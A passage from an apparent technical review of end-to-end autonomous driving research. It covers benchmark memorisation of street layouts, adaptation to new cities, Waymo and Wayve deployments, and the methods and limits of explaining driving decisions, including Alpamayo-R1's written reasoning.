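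NC (no at-fault collisions) falls if the car causes a collision, and DAC (drivable area compliance) is zero if the car leaves the road. TTC measures how close the car comes to a collision, EP measures its progress, and C measures the passenger's comfort. Each of these three has a fixed weight $w$. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, even a smooth, quick plan scores zero if it cuts across a kerb. Researchers usually report the average over all scenes, out of 100. Unlike displacement error, this score does not penalise a safe plan for differing from the human driver's.

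### The same scenes, with and without the street in training

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIMv1's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The recordings and traffic differ, but the lanes, kerbs and junctions are the same.

They divided the data again so that training and test scenes come from separate districts, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. All four cities still appear in both the training and test sets. They then trained one copy of each model on the original training set and another on the new one.

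Poh and colleagues tested both copies on the same 7,941 scenes because the copies' own test sets differ in difficulty, which would make comparing scores across them misleading. When each copy was scored on its own set, one model lost only 0.3 points and another gained 2.3. Neither copy had trained on any of the 7,941 scenes, but the original copy had usually trained on other drives along the same street, while the new copy had not. The last two columns of the table divide the scenes by whether one of the original training drives had passed within five metres in the same direction.

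| Model | Input | Original training set | New training set | Loss | Loss on familiar streets | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and LiDAR | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Ego-MLP | The car's own motion | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Ego-MLP has no sensors with which to recognise a street, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly estimates the effect of other differences between the two training sets, such as the share of scenes from each city. The models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points, almost entirely on streets where the original copy had an advantage. On other streets, the two copies of DiffusionDrive did about equally well, as did the two copies of DrivoR. The new copy of Latent TransFuser did better than the original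 there, but Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore.

The study also compared the two copies of DiffusionDrive on scenes that only the original copy had trained on. The gap was about 7 points, hardly more than the 6.9 for new scenes on familiar streets, so having trained on a street helped almost as much as having trained on the test scene itself.

Most of the loss came from plans that failed completely. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while its average on the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Some of these failures came from small errors. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, two of the new copies planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left, so the car left the road and the score fell from 98 to 0. About half of DrivoR's loss came from plans that left the road by less than half a metre.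 DiffusionDrive made larger errors, and almost half of its loss came from plans that left the road by half a metre or more.

### Roads that no camera could see

DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also predict a map of the area around the car from the current sensor data alone. About 65% of that area lies outside the camera images or behind an obstacle. Poh and colleagues compared the predicted maps with the true ones using intersection over union, calculated on areas instead of volumes.

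| DiffusionDrive's map | Original training set | New training set |
|---|---|---|
| Road, visible | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Road, hidden | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Lane centre lines, visible | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Lane centre lines, hidden | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The original copy drew hidden roads about as accurately as visible ones, and hidden lane lines slightly more accurately. A model can predict part of a hidden road because roads tend to continue, which is presumably why the new copy still scored 0.48. The original copy's extra accuracy must come from earlier drives along the same streets.

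Teaching a model to draw maps does not seem to be what makes it store them. When Poh and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser again without the map task, the gap between the two copies of DiffusionDrive hardly changed, at 5.5 points, and the gap for Latent TransFuser widened from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, still lost 3.4 points.

Stored knowledge of streets is useful to a robotaxi that stays within one district, but it could also be dangerous there. In some scenes, the original copies left out a stretch of road because the official map did, even though the cameras showed what looked like road. A model that relies on stored layouts this way might follow a lane's old path after roadworks have moved it.

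The problem also appears on nuScenes, where a similar division by district cut the mapping accuracy of a model called SparseDrive from 55.1 to 22.3. Its average displacement error rose by a quarter, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and its collision rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%. Here each copy of the model was tested on different scenes, so harder streets may explain part of the change.

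### Leaving out Pittsburgh

A new district in a familiar city is an easier test than a new city, so Poh and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh scene from the original training set and retrained the models. On Pittsburgh test scenes, DiffusionDrive fell from 85.8 to 75.0, Latent TransFuser fell from 79.4 to 68.8, and Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points. In the other three cities, no model lost as much as one point.

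In the earlier experiment, DiffusionDrive lost 16.1 points on previously familiar Pittsburgh streets, even though its new training set included other parts of the city. Latent TransFuser lost 7.7. The test scenes differed, so these losses are not directly comparable with the roughly 11 points lost when the whole city was left out. Still, they suggest that unfamiliar streets account for much of a model's loss in an unfamiliar city, at least within one country.

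Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had already reached the opposite conclusion in *Driving on Memory*, that stored locations were unlikely to be the main reason for DrivoR's high scores. They also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test, they removed two towns from the training data for Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving score in those towns was 61.0 with them in training and 61.2 without.

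The two Pittsburgh experiments used different tests. Löwens and colleagues used NAVSIMv2, which scores each scene in two stages. The model plans first from the recorded images, then from artificial images that show the street from positions the car might have reached. Other vehicles also react to the car. Poh and colleagues used only recorded images. When they repeated the experiment on just the first stage of NAVSIMv2, with traffic that did not react, DiffusionDrive lost 19.4 points in Pittsburgh and Latent TransFuser lost 15.9.

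Stored layouts may help less with artificial images, perhaps because the car is no longer on the path that earlier drives took. This is a more likely explanation for the disagreement than the choice of model, but it remains open because Poh and colleagues did not test their models on those images. They also left DrivoR out of their Pittsburgh experiment, but DrivoR had lost 9.1 points on familiar Pittsburgh streets in their comparison by district, so its absence probably does not explain the disagreement.

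The two studies support each other on another point. In their main experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera images of the test scene with features stored from up to ten earlier drives, all within 20 metres of the car. The stored features describe the road but not the current traffic. The table shows DrivoR's NAVSIMv1 scores with different inputs, each added to the car's own speed, acceleration and navigation command.

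| Added input | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9 |
| Detailed road map | 86.6 |
| Features from earlier drives | 91.1 |
| Current camera images | 93.7 |

A model without data on the current traffic scored only 2.6 points lower than one with it. The starting speed and acceleration often show whether the human driver had already begun to brake, and the stored features indicate the crossing or junction ahead. The model also drove slowly in dense areas, which avoids many collisions within four seconds.

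This works much less well on Bench2Drive, where the car starts from a standstill and has to complete a whole route. DrivoR's success rate there fell from 30.5% to 9.5% without current images. High NAVSIM scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar traffic. They show how much a model gains from knowing the road layout, which a developer can supply in a new city by mapping the city.

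### Changing one thing at a time

Moving to another city changes the streets, signs and drivers at once. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) isolates individual changes using 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a situation that the standard simulator lacks, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The benchmark therefore tests how systems handle new situations, but not how they handle new cities.

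All seven learned models tested did worse on the changed routes. Their mean success rate fell from 63% to 48%, and on average a model lost 22.8% of its original success rate. The success rate of a hand-written driving program with access to the simulator's own data fell from 97.0% to 95.3%, so nearly all the changed routes were passable.

Poor perception cannot be the only cause, because PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator and its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. At roadworks, it relied on traffic cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left only the large warning sign, its combined score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++, a model that uses a camera and LiDAR, relied on the sign instead, and its score at roadworks fell from 33 to 0 without the sign. Roadworks in another country may have different cones and signs, so a model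 that has learned to rely on such cues could fail there even if it detects every object.

Some skills carried over better. Four of the models did well enough on the ordinary routes to be analyzed more closely. Their combined score fell by an average of only 7.2% when they had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar. Stickers or snow on a stop sign affected only one of the four. But when a wall printed with a photograph of a road blocked the way, all four drove into it.

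CARLA's graphics and traffic are much simpler than the real world's, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a real car would fail. They are useful because the pairing links each failure to a single change.

### Adjusting the model while it drives

One way to handle an unfamiliar city is to let the model adapt as it drives, which researchers call test-time adaptation. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs no labels and no advance data from the city.

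It changes only a few numbers in the network. Many layers standardise their input $z$ and then rescale it:

$$\text{output}=\gamma\,\frac{z-\text{mean}(z)}{\text{std}(z)}+\beta.$$

The method adjusts only selected values of the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. In SparseDrive, it adjusts 7,680 of 86 million parameters. Fang and colleagues report an average of 0.11% of parameters over six models, but their own counts give about 0.01%.

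With each new frame, the method tries to reduce the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(q_i)+\lVert\hat p-p\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the average uncertainty of the perception outputs, measured as the entropy $H$ of the model's confidence $q_i$ in each output $i$. Raising a detection's confidence from 60% to 95% lowers its entropy from 0.67 to 0.20, whether or not the detection is right. The second term checks the planning. From the previous frame, the method computes where the model would have planned for the car to be now ($\hat p$) and compares this with where the car actually is ($p$).

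A bad update could damage the model, and errors could build up over many frames. The method therefore keeps each adjusted value within 0.005 of its recent moving average. It also restores the previous values if an update does not reduce the error in the second term. For SparseDrive, the whole procedure takes about 18 milliseconds per frame.

Fang and colleagues tested a change of city by training SparseDrive on the Boston part of nuScenes and running it in three districts of Singapore.

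| Test area | Displacement error before | After | Collision rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Adaptation reduced displacement error in every district, but most of the extra error relative to Boston remained. The method removed 36% of that extra error in One-North, which improved most, and only 10% in Holland Village. The Boston error is probably lower than it would be on unfamiliar streets, because the model had probably trained on many of the Boston test streets. Earlier research cited by Poh and colleagues found that about 85% of nuScenes' standard test data overlaps geographically with its training data.

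The second term of the loss raises a more serious doubt. A human drove the car in these recordings, so $p$ is where a Singapore driver chose to go. The method in effect received small demonstrations of local driving, one frame late. In a driverless car, $p$ would result from the model's own plans. If the car carried out a bad plan exactly, its position would match the plan, and the second term would show no error.

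Fang and colleagues also tested the method with the models driving ten simulated routes under heavy image noise. Driving scores improved for all five models. But image noise is a different problem from a new city. Also, where they had tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one that scored best after adaptation.

The first term has its own weakness, because it rewards confidence rather than accuracy. If the model misclassifies a Japanese stop sign as a yield sign with fairly high confidence, lowering the entropy will make it more confident in that error.

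### Practising on a map of the new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) adapts a planner before it reaches the target city by training it in a simulated copy of that city. The method, NOMAD, needs a lane-level map, the speed limits and a rough estimate of traffic density. Like statistical normalisation, which needed only average car sizes, it uses general facts about the target instead of labelled recordings.

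For the move from Boston to Singapore, the researchers first trained a planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenarios. They then took 3,200 pieces of Singapore's road map and generated eight traffic scenarios for each, 25,600 in all. A scenario specifies where each vehicle starts and where it must go, but not how it should drive.

The same planner controls every vehicle, which is why researchers call the method self-play. Ten times a second, each vehicle receives its own speed and destination and the positions of nearby vehicles, lanes and road edges. It then chooses a small change in position and heading. The reward has three parts:

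- +1.0 for reaching the destination;
- −0.75 for a collision;
- −0.75 for leaving the road.

Training makes actions more likely if they lead to a higher reward than expected. The reward has no term for which side of the road to use. But the map includes the direction of traffic, so a vehicle that drives on the right in Singapore, as it would in Boston, will tend to meet others head-on and lose reward.

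A planner that pursued only this reward could learn to reach its destination by swerving or braking in ways that no human would. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the Boston planner:

$$\text{penalty}=0.08\times\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\text{KL}\bigl(\pi_0(\cdot\mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o_t)\bigr).$$

$\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the action probabilities of the Boston planner and the new one, $o_t$ is what the vehicle observes at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps. KL is the same measure of disagreement that DriveOPD uses to train traffic rules into a model. Suppose the Boston planner chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%. A new planner that chooses them with probabilities of 70% and 30% has a KL of 0.12, and one that swaps the original probabilities has a KL of 1.76. Small changes therefore add little penalty, while a swap is worthwhile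 only if it clearly increases the reward. Because $\pi_0$ comes first in the formula, the penalty is especially high when the new planner almost never chooses an action that the Boston planner was likely to choose.

The whole adaptation took 72 processor-hours on NVIDIA A100s. Wang and colleagues then tested the planners on 800 Singapore scenarios kept out of training. Success means reaching the destination within nine seconds. Realism is higher when a planner's movements, such as its speeds, accelerations and gaps, are closer to those of Singapore drivers.

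| Planner | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston, no adaptation | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human paths | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD's figures are ranges because versions from different points in training balance success and realism differently. The human paths score below 100% on success partly because the simulator converts them into its own coarse steps, so NOMAD's higher figure does not mean it drives better than people.

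Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The Boston planner left the road in 36.0% of Singapore scenarios, and NOMAD did so in 0.9%. Collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%, and cases in which the car ran out of time fell from 20.5% to 6.5%. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, the overall failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

Further tests support the idea that the local map matters. The same amount of self-play on Boston scenarios helped much less in Singapore. A system trained by self-play in Singapore without the Boston planner reached its destinations almost every time but drove less like a human. When Wang and colleagues also trained on recordings of Singapore drivers, the results were only modestly better than NOMAD's.

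However, the simulator leaves out much of driving. It doesn't simulate cameras, LiDAR or radar, and it gives the planner the positions of vehicles and lanes directly. A real car would first have to detect them, which unfamiliar vehicles, signs and weather can make harder. The simulator also moves each vehicle straight to its next position without modelling tyres, brakes or slippery roads.

The reward does not cover traffic lights, stop signs or priority, so a planner could ignore the Japanese stop sign and still earn full reward if no other vehicle was in the way. In the main tests, the planner also controlled all the moving vehicles, so they had all learned to drive from the same Boston recordings and the same map. These vehicles could not reproduce the habits of Singapore drivers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map captures little of local driving culture. They present NOMAD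 as a way to adapt a planner with few resources, and the adapted planner would still need testing before it drove on real roads.

### How Waymo and Wayve enter a new city

Waymo's preparation for London covers several things that NOMAD's simulator lacks. According to Waymo's April announcement (2026), the company first tested its cars on a closed course. Local professionals then drove them for tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and engineers used the data to train the software in a simulated London. In the next stage, the software drove on public roads with trained specialists behind the wheel.

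The cars have to learn some things that road maps don't show. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens and the light patterns of emergency vehicles differ from city to city. The cars also learn to recognise police officers and hand signals, and in unusual cases they can ask a remote operator whether someone has the authority to direct them through a red light. Panigrahi said that the service would start with a few cars in an area smaller than the test area.

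Waymo had scheduled the start of a commercial service in London for September 2026. By the middle of that month it still had no permit, according to Popa's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (2026). The company is aiming for 2027 in Tokyo, where local taxi drivers have been gathering data for it. It plans to start in a similar way in Germany, with mapping and tests by specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

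This local driving takes time and money. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo's work in Tokyo as an example of the data collection that NOMAD is meant to reduce. Waymo funds the first author's research. Even if self-play replaced some of the human demonstrations, Waymo would still need supervised driving to test its sensors and software on real streets.

Waymo presents its approach as a safe way to extend its software to new places. The evidence in its announcement comes from the United States, where the company reports that over 170 million driverless miles its cars had 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. The announcement gives no figures for how well the software drives in London. Panigrahi also said that Waymo's models improve as their training data becomes more diverse, which is plausible, but he gave no measurements of how much American driving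 helps in London.

Wayve, a British company, relies more on a general model that it tests in many countries. It has conducted test drives in more than 500 cities across 70 countries, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite Wayve's own account of its test drives as evidence that a large model can drive without local training in cities similar to those it was trained on. They add that cities with very different traffic still require local demonstrations.

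Wayve and Uber launched London's first self-driving taxi service on 3 September 2026, with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars operate under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). As of September, Wayve planned to begin a trial in Tokyo by the end of the year.

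The count of 500 cities comes from Wayve and measures how widely it has tested rather than how well its cars drove. It would be more useful to know how often the safety driver had to take over in each city, with separate figures for streets where the model had trained and streets that were new to it. The same figures from Waymo's supervised driving in London would help show how much Waymo's local preparation adds.

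## How driving systems produce explanations

When a safety driver takes over in a new city, the company knows that the car needed help, but not what its software was responding to. Engineers can investigate with heat maps, counterfactuals or readouts from explicit modules. Some newer systems also write a reason in words.

These methods explain the braking in the invented Tokyo example differently. The car fails to slow for the triangular stop sign and is travelling at 8 metres per second when a cyclist crosses 8 metres ahead. It then brakes hard. The outputs in the table are also invented.

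| Method | Input | Output for this scene | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The network, the images and one chosen output | A bright patch over the cyclist, a faint one over the sign | What the network took either object to be |
| Counterfactual | The network and edited images | Without the cyclist, no hard braking; with an American stop sign, earlier braking | How the network reached its decision |
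| Module readout | The log of objects, rules and costs | A cyclist 8 metres ahead, no stop sign, braking as the cheapest path | Why perception missed the sign |
| Written sentence | The images, and sometimes the planned path | "Braking for a cyclist ahead" | Whether that reason produced the braking |

### Heat maps of influential pixels

A heat map colours each part of an image by its influence on one output, such as the planned braking. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Such a map can miss an important object. Suppose the planned braking increases as a cyclist becomes more visible, but reaches its maximum when the cyclist is half visible. Once the cyclist is fully visible, slightly changing a pixel there doesn't affect the braking, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank over the cyclist.

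Integrated Gradients avoids this by fading the image in from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and adding up the gradients on the way. For an output $F$ and image $x$, pixel $i$ receives the credit

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The credits add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, the output for the real image minus the output for the baseline. If the car would not brake for a black image and nothing else in the scene matters, the credits for the cyclist's pixels add up to 6.

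*TuringPAI* (2026) applied this method to planned paths across seven cameras, in one left turn by day and another by night. One model version's map highlighted a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, more than another version's did. *TuringPAI* suggests only that this may reflect an extra visual cue, and a comparison by eye can't support a stronger claim.

Attention maps come from weights that the network computes. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving network that divides its view into 240 regions. The network gives each region's features $x_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on only the sum $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. A region with no weight therefore contributes nothing to the decision, but a region with a high weight may not matter either. Penalising weights that were spread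 over many regions made the maps easier to read, but the strongest penalty raised the average error in predicted acceleration from 2.29 to 5.02 metres per second squared.

Heat maps may also misrepresent how a network reached its decision. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews earlier evidence that some maps depend little on the network's parameters. Several methods ranked the importance of pixels hardly better than chance, and image changes too small to see could alter a map.

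Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image influenced the network, not how the network interpreted them. A faint patch over the Tokyo sign could mean that the network had not recognised the sign, or that it had classified it as "yield" and detected nobody to yield to. The same limit applies when researchers use maps to study a model's move between countries. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) used them to study an American steering model adapted to Australian highways.

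### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the scene that would have changed the decision. If $D$ is the decision and $d$ measures how much two scenes differ, the counterfactual for scene $x$ is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{such that}\quad D(x')\neq D(x).$$

Engineers search for the smallest change that would alter the decision by editing the images and running the network again. In the Tokyo example, deleting the cyclist would prevent the hard braking, and replacing the triangular stop sign with an American octagon a few seconds earlier might also prevent it. Which change is smaller depends on whether $d$ counts pixels, objects or video frames. Engineers could learn from the first edit that the car braked for the cyclist, and from the second that it had to brake hard because it hadn't recognised the stop sign.

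Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, used a related method on Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA's vision-language-action model (VLA). They removed one object at a time from 210 street scenes rather than searching for the smallest change, then filled the gap with realistic background and measured how far the planned path moved. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one.

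These rankings were unstable. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 40% of the top three objects in a scene stayed in the top three. Panda and colleagues infer that the model rarely relies on a single object, but random variation in the paths could also explain the result, because the model generates each path from noise. The researchers also blanked out every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, whereas NVIDIA trained the model on four cameras with four frames each. The tennis racket result may therefore reveal little about how the model normally drives.

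Edited scenes can also help researchers find the internal features involved in a decision. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) turned green lights red and added stop signs and pedestrians, then recorded which features in the planner responded. It then increased those features without editing the image. Increasing features that had responded strongly to a reason to stop tended to increase braking. An engineer could use this method to check whether a Japanese stop sign activates the same features as an American one.

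### Readouts from explicit modules

A system with explicit modules needs no reconstruction, because its log already contains the objects it detected, the rules it applied and the cost of each path it considered. A typical planner computes the cost of a path $p$ as a weighted sum,

$$J(p)=\sum_k w_k\,c_k(p),$$

and chooses the path with the lowest total. The log for the Tokyo braking might contain these weighted costs:

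| Candidate path | Collision risk | Traffic rules | Discomfort | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Swerve | 35 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 54 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 20 |

The car braked because the risk of a collision outweighed the discomfort. An investigator could then check the log from a few seconds earlier to see whether driving through the junction without stopping had carried no traffic-rule penalty. If the log showed that the perception system had missed the stop sign, the investigator would still need a heat map or a counterfactual to find out why.

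Some learned planners offer part of this detail. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) studies a planner that scores candidate paths, with separate outputs for different components of the score. The method identifies which internal features are active and how much each one raised or lowered a given component. It therefore separates detecting a car ahead from using that detection to reject a path. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, because people did not choose the features as they did the entries in a modular log.

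### From describing drivers to answering questions

The first large dataset of written driving explanations, BDD-X, came from the same 2018 study as the attention maps. It covers 77 hours of American dashboard video with about 26,000 annotated actions. Annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote what the driver did and why, for example that the car slowed because the light was red. They did not know what the driver was thinking, so the reasons are observers' guesses.

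Kim and colleagues first trained a network to reproduce the drivers' acceleration and steering. They then froze it and trained a second network to write explanations from the images and the first network's outputs. In some versions, they also made the second network's attention match the first's, so that both relied on similar parts of the scene. Human judges rated 66.0% of explanations from the best version with matched attention as correct, and 64.0% without matching, a difference of five clips out of 250. The judges could not tell what the driving network had computed, so their ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to that computation.

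Later datasets tied explanations more closely to objects. BDD-OIA, which *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes, labels the objects that influenced each decision. Some of its labels are wrong. In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Hu, Jing and colleagues show a label that gives a green traffic light as a reason when no traffic light is visible.

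DriveLM (2024) replaced the single explanation with linked questions about perception, prediction and planning. For the Tokyo scene, the answers might be that a cyclist is ahead, that the cyclist will cross the car's path and that the car should brake. This makes it easier to find the step where a model went wrong, but good answers do not guarantee good driving. *SimLingo* warns that a model's answers can be inconsistent with its actions unless training ties the two together.

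Wayve announced LINGO-1 in September 2023 in *Robot car talk*. It commented on driving scenes and answered questions about them, but did not control the car. The Decoder reported that the model was trained on data from London and reached about 60% of human drivers' accuracy. Its successor, LINGO-2, generated both a driving path and a commentary. According to Wayve's announcement in Automotive World, it was the first vision-language-action (VLA) model tested on public roads.

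### How NVIDIA made Alpamayo-R1's labels

Alpamayo-R1, the VLA introduced earlier, writes an explanation before it plans. NVIDIA trained it on "chain of causation" labels, which were meant to avoid three faults in earlier datasets. Some explanations in those datasets were vague, such as advice to be cautious. Others mentioned irrelevant details such as sunny weather, or causes that appeared only later in the video. Each new label contains a driving decision, the factors behind it and a short text that connects them. The decision comes from a fixed list with seven options for speed and eight for steering, and a label can have at most one of each.

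For a sudden event, annotators work from a moment about half a second before the car reacts. They watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark anything that might matter, such as a cyclist crossing. They then watch the next six seconds, choose the decision and write the explanation using only the factors already marked. A second annotator checks every label, and auditors review 10–20% of them.

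Human labelling is slow, so NVIDIA used models such as GPT-5 to label most of the 700,000 clips in a similar way. GPT-5 also graded the labels, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make itself. But *Alpamayo-R1* reports that GPT-5's grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time.

The labelling rules limit what the model can learn to explain. Annotators discard clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so the human-made labels should contain no examples of a car missing a stop sign. Annotators also favour the most immediate cause of an action. A model trained on these labels would probably attribute the Tokyo braking to the cyclist and leave out the sign. Like the BDD-X explanations, the labels record how an observer understood the driving.

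### How Alpamayo-R1 connects text and path

As described earlier, Alpamayo-R1 refines random noise into a path, using both the images and the text. NVIDIA calls the network that does this the action expert. Given the images and the car's recent motion, $o$, and the reasoning trace, $r$, it corrects its values for acceleration and curvature, $a_t$, in small steps:

$$a_{t+\delta}=a_t+\delta\,v(a_t,o,r).$$

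Here $v$ is the correction the expert computes at each step. With $\delta=0.1$, it takes ten steps. A simple model of the car's motion then turns the values into positions.

In the first of three training stages, the model learns to produce paths. The VLM learns to write each path as 128 tokens in the same sequence as the text, while the action expert learns to produce the smooth version that the car uses. NVIDIA prevents the expert's errors from changing the VLM. In the second stage, the model learns to imitate the chain-of-causation labels together with the recorded paths.

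The third stage uses reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. A large reasoning model grades each text from 0 to 5 against the reference label. A simple program checks whether the action in the text matches the path, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A further reward covers collisions, comfort and closeness to the human driver's path. NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters.

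| Training | Average path error | Grade for text | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 62% | 6.9% |
| + reward for text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 53% | 5.8% |
| + reward for text and matching | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 85% | 6.2% |
| + all rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 83% | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the explanatory text raised its grade by almost half, but the text then matched the model's driving path less often. The matching reward corrected this. However, the text and path would also match if the model derived each separately from the images, so the 85% match does not show that the text influenced the path.

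NVIDIA has since released larger models. The first public version, described in *Alpamayo 1* (2025), has about 10 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), version 1.5 was trained on data that includes 3 million reasoning traces and can now answer users' questions. The card still gives the small model's gains from reinforcement learning, with a note to update them when results for the larger model are available.

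The newest version has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.7 million traces, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). It can also output a named action, such as yielding, and the image coordinates of objects. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* suggests using it to train smaller models for cars and to evaluate their outputs. If the large model writes a reason for a path that a smaller model planned, that reason is an outside observer's account.

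### Three ways to wire text and path

What a written reason reveals depends on how the text and path are connected.

| Wiring | Example | Effect of changing only the text | What the text is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system plans the path, then writes the text | BDD-X network | None on that path | How a second network describes the decision |
| The text feeds the path | ORION, Alpamayo | The path may change | Information that the planner received |
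| The system produces both from shared features | VLAD | None | Information in the shared features |

The BDD-X network generates its text after choosing the action, so the text cannot have caused the action. Matching the attention maps of the driving network and the text-writing network makes the text more likely to mention something in a region that the driving network used, but the text can still misdescribe it.

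Text can be a cause of the planned path when the planner receives it as input. *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes ORION as answering questions about the scene, the objects and the driving decision, then compressing the result into a single token for the planner. The compression may lose some of the stated reasons. If a planner received information about a cyclist only through the text, braking for the cyclist would depend on the text. Alpamayo's planner also has access to the images, so only an experiment can show how much the text contributes.

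*VLAD* (Gariboldi, Tokida and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from a VLM and a separate planner. The VLM produces a command about direction, such as going straight or turning left, and a written rationale. The planner receives the command and the camera images, but not the rationale. In the Tokyo scene, the VLM might output "go straight" and write that the car must brake for a cyclist, but the planner would decide to brake without receiving that sentence. The text would suggest that the VLM had detected the cyclist, but not that the car braked because of the cyclist. Gariboldi and colleagues say that the explanations ensure "complete transparency", but this design cannot provide it.

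Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 130 methods, that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action. A log should therefore record how the system's components are connected as well as the text. It should also record which text belongs to which path, because the Alpamayo software can generate several text-path pairs for one scene (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026).

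### How long a written reason can be

Writing an explanation delays the car's reaction. In NVIDIA's tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, 70 of which it spent writing 40 tokens, or roughly 30 English words. A version that wrote nothing took 29 milliseconds. At the same speed, a 100-token explanation would take 175 milliseconds and bring the total to about 204, twice the 100-millisecond limit that NVIDIA considers typical for real-time driving. Within that limit, the system can mention a cyclist and perhaps one other factor, but it can't describe the whole scene.

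Other tests measured much longer times. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 took 703.8 milliseconds to produce a plan, during which the Tokyo car would travel 5.6 metres. FlashDrive's changes reduced the time to 155.4 milliseconds, cutting the distance to 1.2 metres. The average error of a single planned path also fell, from 1.87 to 1.66 metres, but the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.80 to 0.91 metres. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that generating text took 78.5% of the model's running time.

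### Models that reason without words

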